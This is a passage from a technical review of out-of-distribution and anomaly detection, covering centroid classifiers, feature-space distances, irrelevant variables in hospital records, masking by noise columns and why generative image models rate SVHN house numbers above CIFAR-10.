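Here f(x) is the network's feature vector, W_c is a matrix learned for class c, n is the number of dimensions of the centroid, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The scores do not have to add up to one, so they can all be close to zero when the input is far from every class.

Training pulls the features of each example towards the correct centroid and away from the others. But it doesn't determine where the features of an unusual input go, and if they land on a centroid, the input looks normal. The guarantee for RBF networks relies on measuring distances between the inputs themselves, so it doesn't apply to distances between features.

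To prevent collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues add a gradient penalty to the loss:

λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)².

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how fast the sum of the scores changes as the input changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This two-sided penalty discourages gradients that are too small or too large. A one-sided version, λ max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1), only discourages large gradients. If a network's output doesn't depend on its input, the gradient is zero, so the one-sided penalty is zero and the two-sided penalty is λ. On the crescents, the two-sided penalty produced high certainty near the training data and low certainty elsewhere. With the one-sided penalty, or with no penalty, areas of high certainty extended well beyond the data.

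They also trained the method on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers.

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Centroids, no penalty | 0.861 | 94.2% |
| Centroids, two-sided penalty | 0.927 | 93.2% |
| One ordinary network | 0.906 | 94.1% |
| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 0.933 | 95.2% (size not given) |

Without the penalty, the centroids did worse than an ordinary classifier. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the images within each class vary so much that pulling them all to one centroid encourages collapse. The penalty brought the method close to the ensemble with much less computation at test time, but it reduced accuracy by one percentage point. The penalty mattered much less when the training data were pictures of clothing and the OOD images were handwritten digits. The AUROC was 0.948 without it, 0.955 with a weak one and 0.932 with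 a stronger one, while accuracy fell from 92.4% to 92.0%. An ordinary network scored 0.843 on the same test, so most of the gain came from the centroids.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues say they can't fully explain why the penalty works. The penalty controls only the size of the gradient, so the network can still be insensitive to changes at right angles to the gradient. In the two-variable example, a score that rises with slope 1 in x₁ and doesn't depend on x₂ satisfies the penalty exactly, so the method could still miss x₂ = 1000.

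They also tried an invertible network, which loses no information about its input. It worked well on the crescents, but on larger problems they could not get good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates from it. They concluded that reducing the number of dimensions is an important part of why ordinary networks work.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues that CenterLoss, a training term that pulls features towards the centre of their class, harms OOD detection, and that Mahalanobis distances computed at several scales work better.

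### Useful and useless directions in feature space

A detector may miss an unusual input because the network discarded the information that makes it unusual, or because the detector fails to use information the network kept. Li and colleagues separated these two problems in an experiment with four networks trained on ImageNet. Two were ResNets and two were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes absent from the training set; Textures, a collection of surface patterns; and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

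Li and colleagues first measured how much information the features contained. For each network and OOD set, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on features from both ordinary and OOD images, then tested it on unseen images. No real detector gets OOD examples of exactly the kind it will face, so they treat the oracle's remaining error as unavoidable for any detector that uses those features. On the harder sets, the oracle could not fully separate the two kinds of image. Because it is linear, though, it could miss a difference that a more flexible classifier would find, so its error only estimates the limit.

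They then used some of the same information to improve the Mahalanobis distance. They found the main directions in which the ordinary and OOD features vary, taken together, and kept the best 32, 64, 128 or 256. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap to the oracle, so the features did contain the information needed to detect OOD inputs, but the standard distance had mixed it with too much irrelevant information.

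Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and unusual inputs differ from ordinary ones only in one feature, which is shifted by 3 standard deviations. A distance based on that feature alone has an AUROC of 0.97. The AUROC falls to about 0.76 when the distance uses 32 features, including the shifted one, and to about 0.58 when it uses all 512. It falls because random variation in the other features outweighs the shift.

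Leaving out the useless directions is difficult because which ones are useless depends on the OOD data. With one transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist considerably worse. Two existing methods try to select or reweight directions using only the training data. They improved the transformers' results little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse.

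Li and colleagues found similar limits for confidence scores. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network can reasonably have low confidence in its label for an ordinary image. Confidence scores distinguished these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. But networks' confidence was as high on striped textures as on ordinary images. A threshold on the largest probability that passed 95% of ordinary images also passed 66.5% of OOD images, averaged over 14 networks and the three OOD sets.

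Some of the examples count less against classifiers than others. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may well be able to judge those pairs correctly. Accepting them is a failure only if the aim is to detect any change of source.

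### Missing familiar features

Classifiers discard much of the information in their inputs, yet their scores still often detect new objects. Vaze and colleagues found that detectors based on the largest logit match more elaborate methods if the classifier is trained well. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that these detectors react to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A logit is a weighted sum of features, many of which respond to something in the image, such as a wheel or a wing. On this hypothesis, a new kind of object activates fewer of the features that count towards any known class, so its largest logit is lower.

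Part of the evidence is a count of active features. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images from those classes activated about ten features above a certain level, while images from the other four classes activated about six.

They also blurred the main object in photographs and recorded which features changed, to separate object features from background features. For the novel image with the lowest maximum logit, they compared each feature's contribution with its average for the predicted class. Features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for a drop of 6.2. Features that normally stay low when the object is present, and count against the class when active, accounted for another 1.1. The other two groups together accounted for less than 0.2. Across 857 novel images, the first group accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. These results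 come from image networks with a particular set of classes, but they agree well with the hypothesis.

If the hypothesis is right, classifiers should miss new objects that share features with familiar ones. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) gives the example of rockets, which lie close to airplanes in feature space and so look too normal. To address this, it adds a second score for anything in the input that the learned features don't explain. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for confidently mistaking new categories for similar known ones.

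A detector that looks for missing features will not react to an extreme value in an irrelevant variable. At (1, 1000), x₁ is ordinary, so no familiar feature is missing. If the classifier has a leftover weight on x₂, the largest logit may even rise. New objects in images tend to lower the largest logit, so good results on images are weak evidence that the same score will detect extreme values in a table of measurements.

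### The case for using the classifier anyway

Defenders of classifier-based detection can point out that the classifier's features are at least connected to its predictions. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, argue that uncertainty should be high only for those OOD inputs on which the model performs badly. A density model of the raw inputs does not measure how well the classifier handles them. Postels and colleagues instead fitted density models to the activations of networks, without changing how the networks were trained. Densities from deeper layers gave uncertainty estimates similar to those of ensembles with less computation, while earlier layers were more likely to mark new data as OOD. This would be expected if each layer discards some information that later layers can't recover.

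They also tried to make the features keep more information about the input by adding a second network that had to reconstruct the input from them, so that ignoring part of the input would increase the loss. OOD detection improved, but the uncertainty became less clearly related to the model's errors on inputs close to the training data. A hospital might therefore have to choose between detecting strange records more reliably and having a better estimate of how reliable the predictions are for slightly unusual patients.

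A more direct response is to train on more varied data. A network that has to distinguish many kinds of object needs more features, and some of them will also respond to new objects. Li and colleagues, who also criticize density models, accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps. On ImageNet-OOD, thresholding the largest probability missed 83% of OOD images with a ResNet-18, but 56% with a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. Another score computed from the same transformer's logits reduced this to 45%. The oracle's error for that transformer was still above 5%, and the available detectors did much worse than the oracle.

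Pretraining may improve detection partly because the network has already seen the test images. The ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection than ImageNet. Among 54 networks, Li and colleagues saw a jump in detection for some that were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although their accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed.

Training the classifier on examples of OOD data has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but did poorly on hamsters and mice. When they instead trained a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about a large set of other images, it detected most kinds of new object better, but its accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of the familiar classes.

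Pretrained features may be most useful without retraining. In tests by Yang and colleagues, distances in an unchanged pretrained network's feature space gave a false-positive rate of 0.9% for images from other domains but 79.7% for new classes within the domain. They therefore use the pretrained network to reject images from the wrong domain, then use a classifier trained on the task to look for unfamiliar classes among the rest. They set the first threshold to pass 99% of training images, so about one ordinary image in a hundred triggers an alarm before the classifier's score is considered.

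## When a variable is irrelevant, and whether its unusual values should be flagged

A density model reacts to an unusual value in any variable, while a classifier reacts mainly to variables that help it predict the label. Whether a detector should react to other variables depends on why they are irrelevant. "Irrelevant" has at least four meanings, and a variable can be irrelevant in one sense but not in another.

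### Four meanings of "irrelevant"

So far, "irrelevant" has meant that a variable adds no information about the label in the training data, given the other variables. A classifier can learn only this kind of irrelevance from its training data. A variable may also be irrelevant because it has no causal influence on the outcome, no bearing on whether the record is trustworthy, or no importance to the person the record describes.

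| Variable | Predicts the label in training? | Influences the outcome? | Bears on whether the record is trustworthy? | Matters to the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of a distant planet | no | no | rarely | no |
| Hospital identifier | often | not by itself | yes | no |
| Side marker on an X-ray | sometimes | no | yes | only if someone confuses left and right |
| Glucose in the wrong unit, in a column the model ignores | no | possibly | yes | yes |

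The planet's temperature, from the example by van Amersfoort and colleagues, comes closest to being irrelevant in every sense. But suppose this column usually contains values near −180 °C and one record has 37. Somebody has probably shifted the columns, and the 37 is the patient's body temperature. In that case, the model is reading other measurements from the wrong columns too.

A hospital's identification number has no effect on anyone's health, but it predicts death if some hospitals admit sicker patients than others. A classifier trained on records from 20 hospitals may therefore use the number, although it has learned nothing about hospital 21. A density model gives almost no probability to a number absent from its training data, so it may flag every patient from hospital 21. The first few alarms are useful because the new hospital may have different equipment or report in different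 units, but by the thousandth patient the alarms add no useful information.

Radiographers put a small letter on an X-ray as a marker for the left or right side. The marker doesn't cause disease, but if a ward for very ill patients uses its own style of marker, the style predicts the diagnosis, and a classifier may come to rely on it. The marker is then relevant in the training data, although a good model should ignore it. A reversed marker still deserves attention because someone may have flipped the image.

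The glucose example is the hardest for a classifier. A blood glucose of 5.5 mmol/L is the same as 99 mg/dL. If the model ignores glucose, a 99 in a column that should contain mmol/L doesn't change the prediction. But a laboratory that sent glucose in the wrong unit may have done the same with creatinine, a measure of kidney function that the model does use. A creatinine of 5 mg/dL (about 440 µmol/L) indicates severe kidney disease, but a model that expects µmol/L would treat the 5 as an extremely low value. The 99 is also dangerous in itself, because a doctor who read it as mmol/L might give insulin to a patient who doesn't need it.

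*ADBench* (2022), a benchmark for anomaly detection in tables, lists inconsistent measurement units as one cause of irrelevant columns, which make anomalies harder to find. The benchmark treats such a column as noise that shouldn't affect a good detector, but in a hospital's data the inconsistent units are a fault that someone should fix.

Treatment can also make a variable with a strong causal effect look statistically irrelevant. Suppose doctors at one hospital correct every abnormal potassium level within minutes. Potassium would then predict little about who survives there, and a classifier trained on that hospital's data would learn to ignore it. The classifier would still ignore potassium at a hospital where treatment takes hours.

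### Reasons to flag unusual values

As the two-variable example showed, training data can't rule out that a variable starts to matter beyond the range they cover. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) give an example in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. It uses CartPole, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Their agent chose each push by simulating its effect. They then changed the physics of the world without updating the agent's simulation.

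Boult and colleagues were surprised to find that moderate changes in gravity or in the strength of the push made no difference to how well the agent balanced the pole in CartPole. The task became impossible at the extremes, because a very weak push couldn't counter gravity and a very strong one immediately tipped the pole past its limit of 12 degrees. Data from the moderate range alone would suggest that the strength of the push is irrelevant. They warn against deciding in advance what matters to a task, because new conditions can have unpredictable effects. CartPole is a very simple simulation, so it shows that a variable can matter only at its extremes, but not how common this is among medical measurements.

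A few extreme values in the training data may not be enough to show that such values predict the outcome. Suppose that a measurement exceeds some level in one patient out of 10,000, and that 60% of those patients die. A training set of 20,000 records would contain about two such patients, and there is a 16% chance that both survived.

One reply is that ordinary records often fall outside the training range. If a variable is continuous and a new record comes from the same distribution as N training records, the new value is the largest or smallest of all N + 1 with probability 2/(N + 1). With 10,000 training records and 588 independent variables, 11% of ordinary records have at least one value outside the training range. Most of these values are only slightly outside it. The argument therefore supports an alarm only for values far beyond the range, and only in variables that could plausibly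 have an effect there.

The other reason to flag an unusual value is that it may indicate further errors. Dietterich's *Anomaly Detection in Machine Learning and Computer Vision* lists typing errors, interchanged values and test results combined from two patients as examples of corrupted data. A typing error usually affects one field, but combining two patients' results can make many fields wrong.

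An impossible value in a column the model doesn't use is stronger evidence that other fields are wrong when such values usually come from a shared cause, such as shifted columns, than when they usually come from isolated typing errors. Suppose a shared cause makes several fields wrong in 1% of records, and half of these have an impossible value in the unused column. Suppose also that isolated typing errors put an impossible value there in 0.1% of the other records. Out of 100,000 records, the impossible value would appear in 500 of the 1,000 with several wrong fields and 99 of the other 99,000. So 83% of the records with an impossible value would have other wrong fields, compared with 1% of all records. If isolated typing errors affected that column in 5% of the other records, the figure would be only 9%. A hospital could estimate these rates by checking a sample of its own records.

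Detecting impossible values doesn't require a density model. A rule that rejects any potassium above 15 mmol/L would catch the mistyped 45 and cause almost no false alarms. But a separate limit for each column can't catch values that are wrong only in combination. For example, a record might list a systolic blood pressure of 80 and a diastolic pressure of 120. Both numbers occur in real patients, but systolic pressure is by definition higher than diastolic, so someone has swapped them. A density model that has learned how the two pressures vary together would give this record a very low score. A rule could also catch this case, but catching all such errors with rules would require someone to think of every combination in advance.

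### Reasons not to flag them

Many unusual values are harmless. Dietterich calls an anomaly that has no bearing on the task a "nuisance novelty". His examples are irrelevant features of internet traffic and changes in an image's background. He points out that anomaly detectors have a significant false-alarm rate in most applications, so a person has to examine each alarm. Alarms caused by harmless changes take up that person's time.

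*Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) describes a camera that someone knocks over, which rotates its picture. A system that recognises people's activities should still recognise them. If it keeps reporting new kinds of activity instead, the rotation is a nuisance novelty. These reports are wrong and unhelpful, partly because they attribute the change to the activities rather than the camera. A single message that the camera has moved would be correct and useful.

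Boult and colleagues define nuisance novelty in terms of regret, the extra loss from an action compared with the best available one. World regret depends on the complete state of the world, while observation regret depends only on what the agent can observe. A novelty is a nuisance if the two differ significantly. This definition is broader than Dietterich's because it includes harmful changes that look harmless as well as harmless changes that look harmful. Boult and colleagues call a novelty "managed" if it has almost no effect on performance. An extreme planet temperature would count as managed for the ideal classifier.

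CartPole also shows that the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Changing the strength of the push and adding a steady sideways force both made the agent's predictions of the cart and pole less accurate, and larger changes caused larger errors. But over a moderate range, only the sideways force made the agent worse at balancing the pole. A detector based on prediction errors would react to both changes, although the agent could safely ignore moderate changes in the strength of the push.

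Whether a missed change counts as a failure depends on the task. Boult and colleagues imagine a second cart that the agent can't observe and that never affects the first. Changes to the second cart matter only if the task includes reporting anything new as well as balancing the pole. Similarly, a system that predicts deaths can ignore a wrong unit in a column it doesn't use, unless it is also supposed to check the records.

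Generalizing across harmless changes also conflicts with detecting them, and Li and colleagues argue that developers have to choose between the two. When a classifier receives a noisy image or a scan from another hospital, its users may prefer a correct prediction to a warning. Developers therefore design networks, and alter the training images, so that such changes have little effect on the predictions. If they succeed completely, the classifier gives an image and its altered copy the same label probabilities, and any score computed from those probabilities has an AUROC of 0.5 for telling the two apart, which is no better than chance. Training the network to be unsure about unfamiliar images makes its predictions more sensitive to such changes, which is consistent with the loss of accuracy that Li and colleagues measured.

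A separate density model avoids this conflict, because the classifier can ignore the change while the density model detects it. Someone still has to decide what to do when the density model flags an input, and a low density doesn't show that the classifier's prediction is wrong. Van Amersfoort and colleagues make the related point that a generative model can't assess whether a classifier's prediction is reliable for an input that does come from the training distribution.

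Defenders of flagging can also reply that nobody knows in advance which changes are harmless. Boult and colleagues accept that regret can only be assigned afterwards, when the consequences are clear. A hospital could treat scans from a new machine as suspicious at first, compare the predictions with what happened to the patients, and stop the alarms if accuracy held up. Dietterich describes a similar process for finding cyberattacks, in which an analyst repeatedly labels the most suspicious case and the detector updates its scores. He reports that this feedback greatly improved the discovery of malicious activity. But feedback works best when the same harmless change keeps coming back, as when a new machine changes every scan in much the same way. It helps less with isolated typing errors, which can be different each time.

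### False alarms with many variables

False alarms become a more serious problem as the number of variables grows. Suppose a record has 588 independent variables and a separate check on each one flags 0.1% of normal values. The probability that all 588 values pass is 0.999⁵⁸⁸, or about 0.5553, so about 44% of normal records trigger at least one alarm. Real measurements are correlated, which makes alarms cluster in the same records and lowers this percentage, but the average stays at 588 alarms per 1,000 normal records.

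Stricter checks solve this problem. To flag only 1% of normal records in total, each of the 588 checks can flag only about one normal value in 58,500. For a normally distributed variable, the limit must move from 3.3 to 4.3 standard deviations. Extreme laboratory values are often more common than a normal distribution predicts, so a hospital would have to set the limits from its own data.

A density model has one threshold for the whole record. If the threshold is set to flag 1% of normal records, it flags 1% whether there are ten variables or 10,000. But irrelevant variables still affect what causes the alarms. Suppose a record has 100 independent variables with the same distribution, and only one is relevant. Each variable is equally likely to contribute the most to a false alarm, so in 99% of false alarms the largest contribution comes from an irrelevant variable. A doctor who looked up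 the cause of each false alarm would almost always find a variable that has no bearing on the prediction.

### How irrelevant variables hide relevant ones

Irrelevant variables can also prevent a density score from detecting an unusual value in a relevant variable, an effect called masking. For independent standard normal variables, the negative log-density is a constant plus the sum of x²/2 over all variables. Each term has a mean and variance of 1/2, so with d variables the score has a standard deviation of √(d/2), which is about 7 nats for 100 variables and 71 nats for 10,000.

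A value five standard deviations from the mean adds 25/2, or 12.5 nats, to the score, which is 12 more than the average contribution. Those 12 extra nats are 1.7 times the score's standard deviation when there are 100 variables, but only 0.17 times when there are 10,000, which makes them barely noticeable in the total.

| Number of variables | Standard deviation of the score, in nats | AUROC for records with one 5-sigma value | Share of these records flagged, if 1% of normal records are |
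|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | above 0.999 | 100% |
| 100 | 7.1 | 0.89 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 22 | 0.65 | 3.4% |
| 10,000 | 71 | 0.55 | 1.5% |

The 5-sigma value could be in the only variable that matters for the prediction. Distances in a classifier's feature space are diluted in the same way when most directions are useless.

Separate checks on each variable are much better at finding a single extreme value. With 10,000 variables and a total false-alarm rate of 1%, each check may flag about one normal value in a million. This sets the limit at 4.89 standard deviations, so a 5-sigma value always triggers an alarm. The density score would flag a record with one such value only 1.5% of the time. A joint density is better at detecting unusual combinations, such as the swapped blood pressures.

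A density score can detect gross errors despite masking. The mistyped potassium of 45, at 68 standard deviations above the mean, adds about 2,300 nats to the score, enough to stand out even among 10,000 variables. With that many variables, a single value has to be about 21 standard deviations from the mean to raise the score by three of the score's own standard deviations. The score can therefore detect absurd typing errors but miss moderately extreme values, which are more likely to be real and to need treatment.

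Leaving the irrelevant columns out of the density model would reduce the masking and the pointless alarms, but it would also prevent the model from detecting the wrong unit in the glucose column.

### Experiments with added noise columns

Several experiments have measured how much irrelevant columns harm detectors. *ADBench* tested 30 detectors on 57 tables, and in one set of tests it added noise columns, each filled with values drawn uniformly between the minimum and maximum of a randomly chosen real column. The number of noise columns went up to 50% of the input features.

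Unsupervised detectors, which learn without labels, lost up to 10% of their AUROC, and so did semi-supervised ones, which have labels for some anomalies. No fully supervised detector lost more than about 5%. *ADBench* attributes the smaller loss to the labels, which help the detector select useful columns. Decision trees, for example, can leave out a column that doesn't help. Around 1% noise even improved the supervised detectors slightly.

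These results don't show that a classifier of patient outcomes would detect anomalies better than a density model. The supervised detectors in *ADBench* are trained on labels that mark which rows are anomalies, while a classifier of patient outcomes is trained only on "dies" and "survives". The noise values also stay within an ordinary range, so the tests measure masking but not how a detector scores an extreme value in an irrelevant column.

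Kar, Bordoloi and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement*, repeated the noise test on 46 of the tables. They compared 13 existing unsupervised detectors with their own method, MSDE, on four kinds of artificial anomaly. In one kind, each value looks ordinary but the usual relationships between columns are missing. The last column of the table below gives the results for this kind without added noise, and the two columns before it give averages over all four kinds.

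| Detector | Basis of the score | AUROC, no noise | AUROC, 50% noise | AUROC, mismatched values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBOS | a separate histogram for each column | 0.853 | 0.855 | 0.600 |
| ECOD | how extreme each value is within its own column | 0.852 | 0.838 | 0.597 |
| KNN | distance to the nearest training records | 0.910 | 0.872 | 0.895 |
| LOF | local density compared with that of the neighbours | 0.794 | 0.783 | 0.879 |
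| DAGMM | an autoencoder combined with a Gaussian mixture | 0.822 | 0.639 | 0.652 |
| MSDE | how far a record moves when pulled towards denser regions | 0.921 | 0.852 | 0.834 |

Density models varied in their sensitivity to noise, with losses ranging from nothing for HBOS to 0.183 for DAGMM. At the highest noise level, LOF had lost 0.011 and MSDE 0.069, which contradicts Kar and colleagues' description of LOF's degradation as severe and MSDE's as more gradual. KNN improved from 0.910 without noise to 0.919 at 10% noise before falling. At 50% noise, the best detectors were KNN and isolation forest, which scores a record by how few random splits separate it from the rest. Dietterich reports that the same two methods did best in an earlier benchmark of 11,888 tables, which also varied the number of irrelevant columns.

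HBOS and ECOD score each column separately. This may be why they resist noise so well, and it is why they do little better than guessing on mismatched values. In a patient record, methods like these would tolerate the irrelevant columns but miss the swapped blood pressures.

HBOS lost nothing partly because the noise was uniform. Friedland, Gentzel and Jensen (2014), in *Classifier-Adjusted Density Estimation for Anomaly Detection and One-Class Classification*, point out that an independent uniform column multiplies the density of every record by the same constant. If a density model learns this correctly, the ranking of the records doesn't change. Any loss comes from errors in estimating the density.

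Their paper evaluates an existing method that estimates the density with the help of a classifier. It first fits a rough density p₀(x), for example by treating the columns as independent. It then draws artificial records from p₀ and trains a classifier to distinguish them from an equal number of real ones. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that a record is real, the corrected density is

p(x) = p₀(x) × c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

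If p₀ is already correct, the classifier can't distinguish the two kinds of record, so c(x) = 0.5 and the correction factor is 1.

Friedland and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with five informative columns, drawn from a mixture of three Gaussians, and between 0 and 80 uniform noise columns. They measured how closely each detector's ranking of records matched the ranking by true density. LOF did well at first, but its accuracy dropped sharply as they added noise columns. A version of LOF that combines results from random subsets of the columns did much the same. The corrected density's accuracy declined only gradually with a random forest as the classifier, which averages many decision trees. With a nearest-neighbour classifier and a uniform p₀, it fell about as fast as LOF's. As the noise increased, the classifier's correction had less effect, and the results approached those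 of p₀ alone.

LOF dropped sharply with 80 noise columns and five informative ones, but lost only 0.011 in the tests by Kar and colleagues. Those tests and *ADBench* used far less noise. The first test's measure of success also favours density estimates. LOF compares a record with its neighbours and isn't designed to reproduce the overall density, so a poor match doesn't necessarily mean it misses anomalies.

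Uniform columns are also the easiest irrelevant columns for a density model to handle. Suppose that the five informative columns are independent standard normal variables. The score then has a standard deviation of 1.6 nats, and adding 80 uniform columns leaves it unchanged. Adding 80 irrelevant standard normal columns instead raises the standard deviation to 6.5 nats, even if the model knows the density exactly. The AUROC for detecting a 5-sigma value in one of the informative columns then falls from above 0.999 to about 0.90. Most measurements in a patient record are not uniformly distributed, so these experiments probably understate how much irrelevant columns would mask unusual values in a density score there.

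On real tables, whether density estimates or LOF works better depends on the data. Friedland and colleagues averaged results over 13 tables, most with fewer than 40 columns. A simple density estimate that treated the columns as independent had an AUROC of 0.765, and LOF had 0.762. They also used six months of computer-use records from a large business, with 88 columns and a few inserted examples of malicious activity. In the September data, the same density estimate reached 0.960 and LOF only 0.592. In the February data, they reached 0.556 and 0.537, little better than guessing.

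## Why density models can rate unfamiliar images as normal

Irrelevant variables that vary at random push a density score's AUROC towards 0.5, the level of guessing. On images, a density score can do much worse than guessing, because it can rank a whole set of unfamiliar images as more normal than the training data.

### House numbers that score higher than familiar photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. They then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN (Street View House Numbers) dataset. Glow assigned these photographs a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 images, even the ones it had trained on.

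They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The same reversal occurred when they trained Glow on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and tested it on MNIST's handwritten digits.

| Training data | Images scored | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, not used in training | 3.464 |
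| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, not used in training | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 dimensions. The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension therefore adds up to about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats, per image. Nearly the whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted upwards, so a few extreme images did not cause the gap.

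Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem with other data and models. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, also gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA. One trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet, although the gap was modest for the two CIFAR sets. A PixelCNN, which is an autoregressive model, and a variational autoencoder also gave the unfamiliar images higher likelihoods on both pairs in the table. But the effect runs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods than SVHN images.

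Experiments also tested several technical explanations for SVHN's high scores. The high scores came from the term in the flow's log-likelihood that measures how much the flow stretches space. But SVHN still scored higher under a version of Glow that stretches space equally for every input. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows made almost no difference. SVHN scored higher throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented the problem.

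Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured an AUROC of 0.064 for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. Given a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number, the model rated the house number as more normal about 94% of the time. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.906 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on the same two datasets. Reversing the density score would fix the Glow's result on SVHN, but its AUROC would fall from 0.914 to 0.086 on CelebA faces and from 1.000 to 0 on random noise.

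The result for CIFAR-10 and SVHN holds across many models, but the one for FashionMNIST and MNIST depends on the model. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.089 on FashionMNIST and MNIST for PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model. Morningstar and colleagues' variational autoencoder reached 0.931 on the same pair. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports 0.880 on that pair for a residual flow, a newer kind of normalizing flow, but 0.026 for one on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

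### A weaker failure on bacterial DNA

Ren and colleagues looked for the problem in DNA sequences. Programs that identify bacteria from DNA can help doctors diagnose infections, but an estimated 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria. The researchers trained a recurrent neural network, which predicts each DNA letter from the ones before it, on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. They tested it on 250-letter sequences, some from these classes and some from 60 classes discovered after 2016.

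The density score separated old from new bacteria only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.626, though it did not reverse the ranking here. Classifier-based scores also did poorly. The AUROC was 0.634 for the largest label probability, 0.695 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers, and only 0.525 for the Mahalanobis distance in feature space.

The density score depended heavily on GC-content, the share of a sequence's letters that are G or C. It ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria. Related bacteria tend to have similar GC-content, so it gives some indication of a sequence's origin, but it doesn't capture the patterns that distinguish one class from another. An unfamiliar sequence could score higher than a familiar one only because it had more Gs and Cs.

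### A narrow distribution inside a broad one

A short derivation shows how OOD data can have a higher average likelihood than the training data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from the average log-density that a model p_θ gives to inputs from any distribution Q:

E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q‖p_θ) − H(Q).

The entropy H(Q) is the average of −log q(x) over inputs from Q, where q is the true density of Q. It is high when the inputs are spread out. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(Q‖p_θ) is the average of log q(x) − log p_θ(x) over the same inputs, and it measures how poorly the model describes Q. It is zero when the model matches Q exactly and positive otherwise. Adding the entropy and the divergence cancels log q(x) and leaves the average of −log p_θ(x).

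Writing the same equation for the training distribution P and subtracting gives

E_Q[log p_θ] − E_P[log p_θ] = KL(P‖p_θ) − KL(Q‖p_θ) + H(P) − H(Q).

If the model fits its training data well, KL(P‖p_θ) is close to zero, and the OOD inputs have the higher average likelihood whenever H(P) − H(Q) is larger than KL(Q‖p_θ). This can happen even when the model fits the OOD inputs poorly, as long as they are sufficiently less spread out than the training data.

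For example, let P be a standard normal distribution that the model matches exactly, and let Q be a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. The model's average log-density is −0.919 − 1/2 = −1.419 for inputs from P and −0.919 − 0.01/2 = −0.924 for inputs from Q, so the average for Q is 0.495 nats higher. In the decomposition, the entropy of P exceeds that of Q by log 10, or 2.303 nats, and subtracting the KL divergence of 1.808 nats gives the same 0.495.

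The advantage grows to about 1,520 nats over 3,072 independent dimensions. The difference in log-density between a random input from Q and one from P has a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so practically every input from Q scores higher than every input from P. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to justify this step without assuming a particular distribution. If the difference has mean μ > 0 and standard deviation σ, the input from Q scores higher with a probability of at least 1 − σ²/μ², which is more than 99.9% in this example.

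Swapping the two distributions removes the problem. A model trained on the narrow distribution gives inputs from the broad one a log-density 49.5 nats per dimension lower than inputs from the narrow one, because most of the broad inputs lie many of the narrow distribution's standard deviations from its mean. This matches the one-sided results with SVHN and CIFAR-10.

Nalisnick and colleagues found evidence of such nesting in the pixel values. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average colours, but SVHN's pixel values vary less in all three colour channels. Using a second-order approximation of the log-density, they showed that this lower variance alone should give SVHN the higher likelihood under any flow that stretches space equally for every input, whatever the flow's parameters. They concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. To test this, they moved the pixel values of both datasets towards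 middle grey, and the likelihoods rose. They describe the approximation as crude, and it doesn't cover the standard version of Glow.

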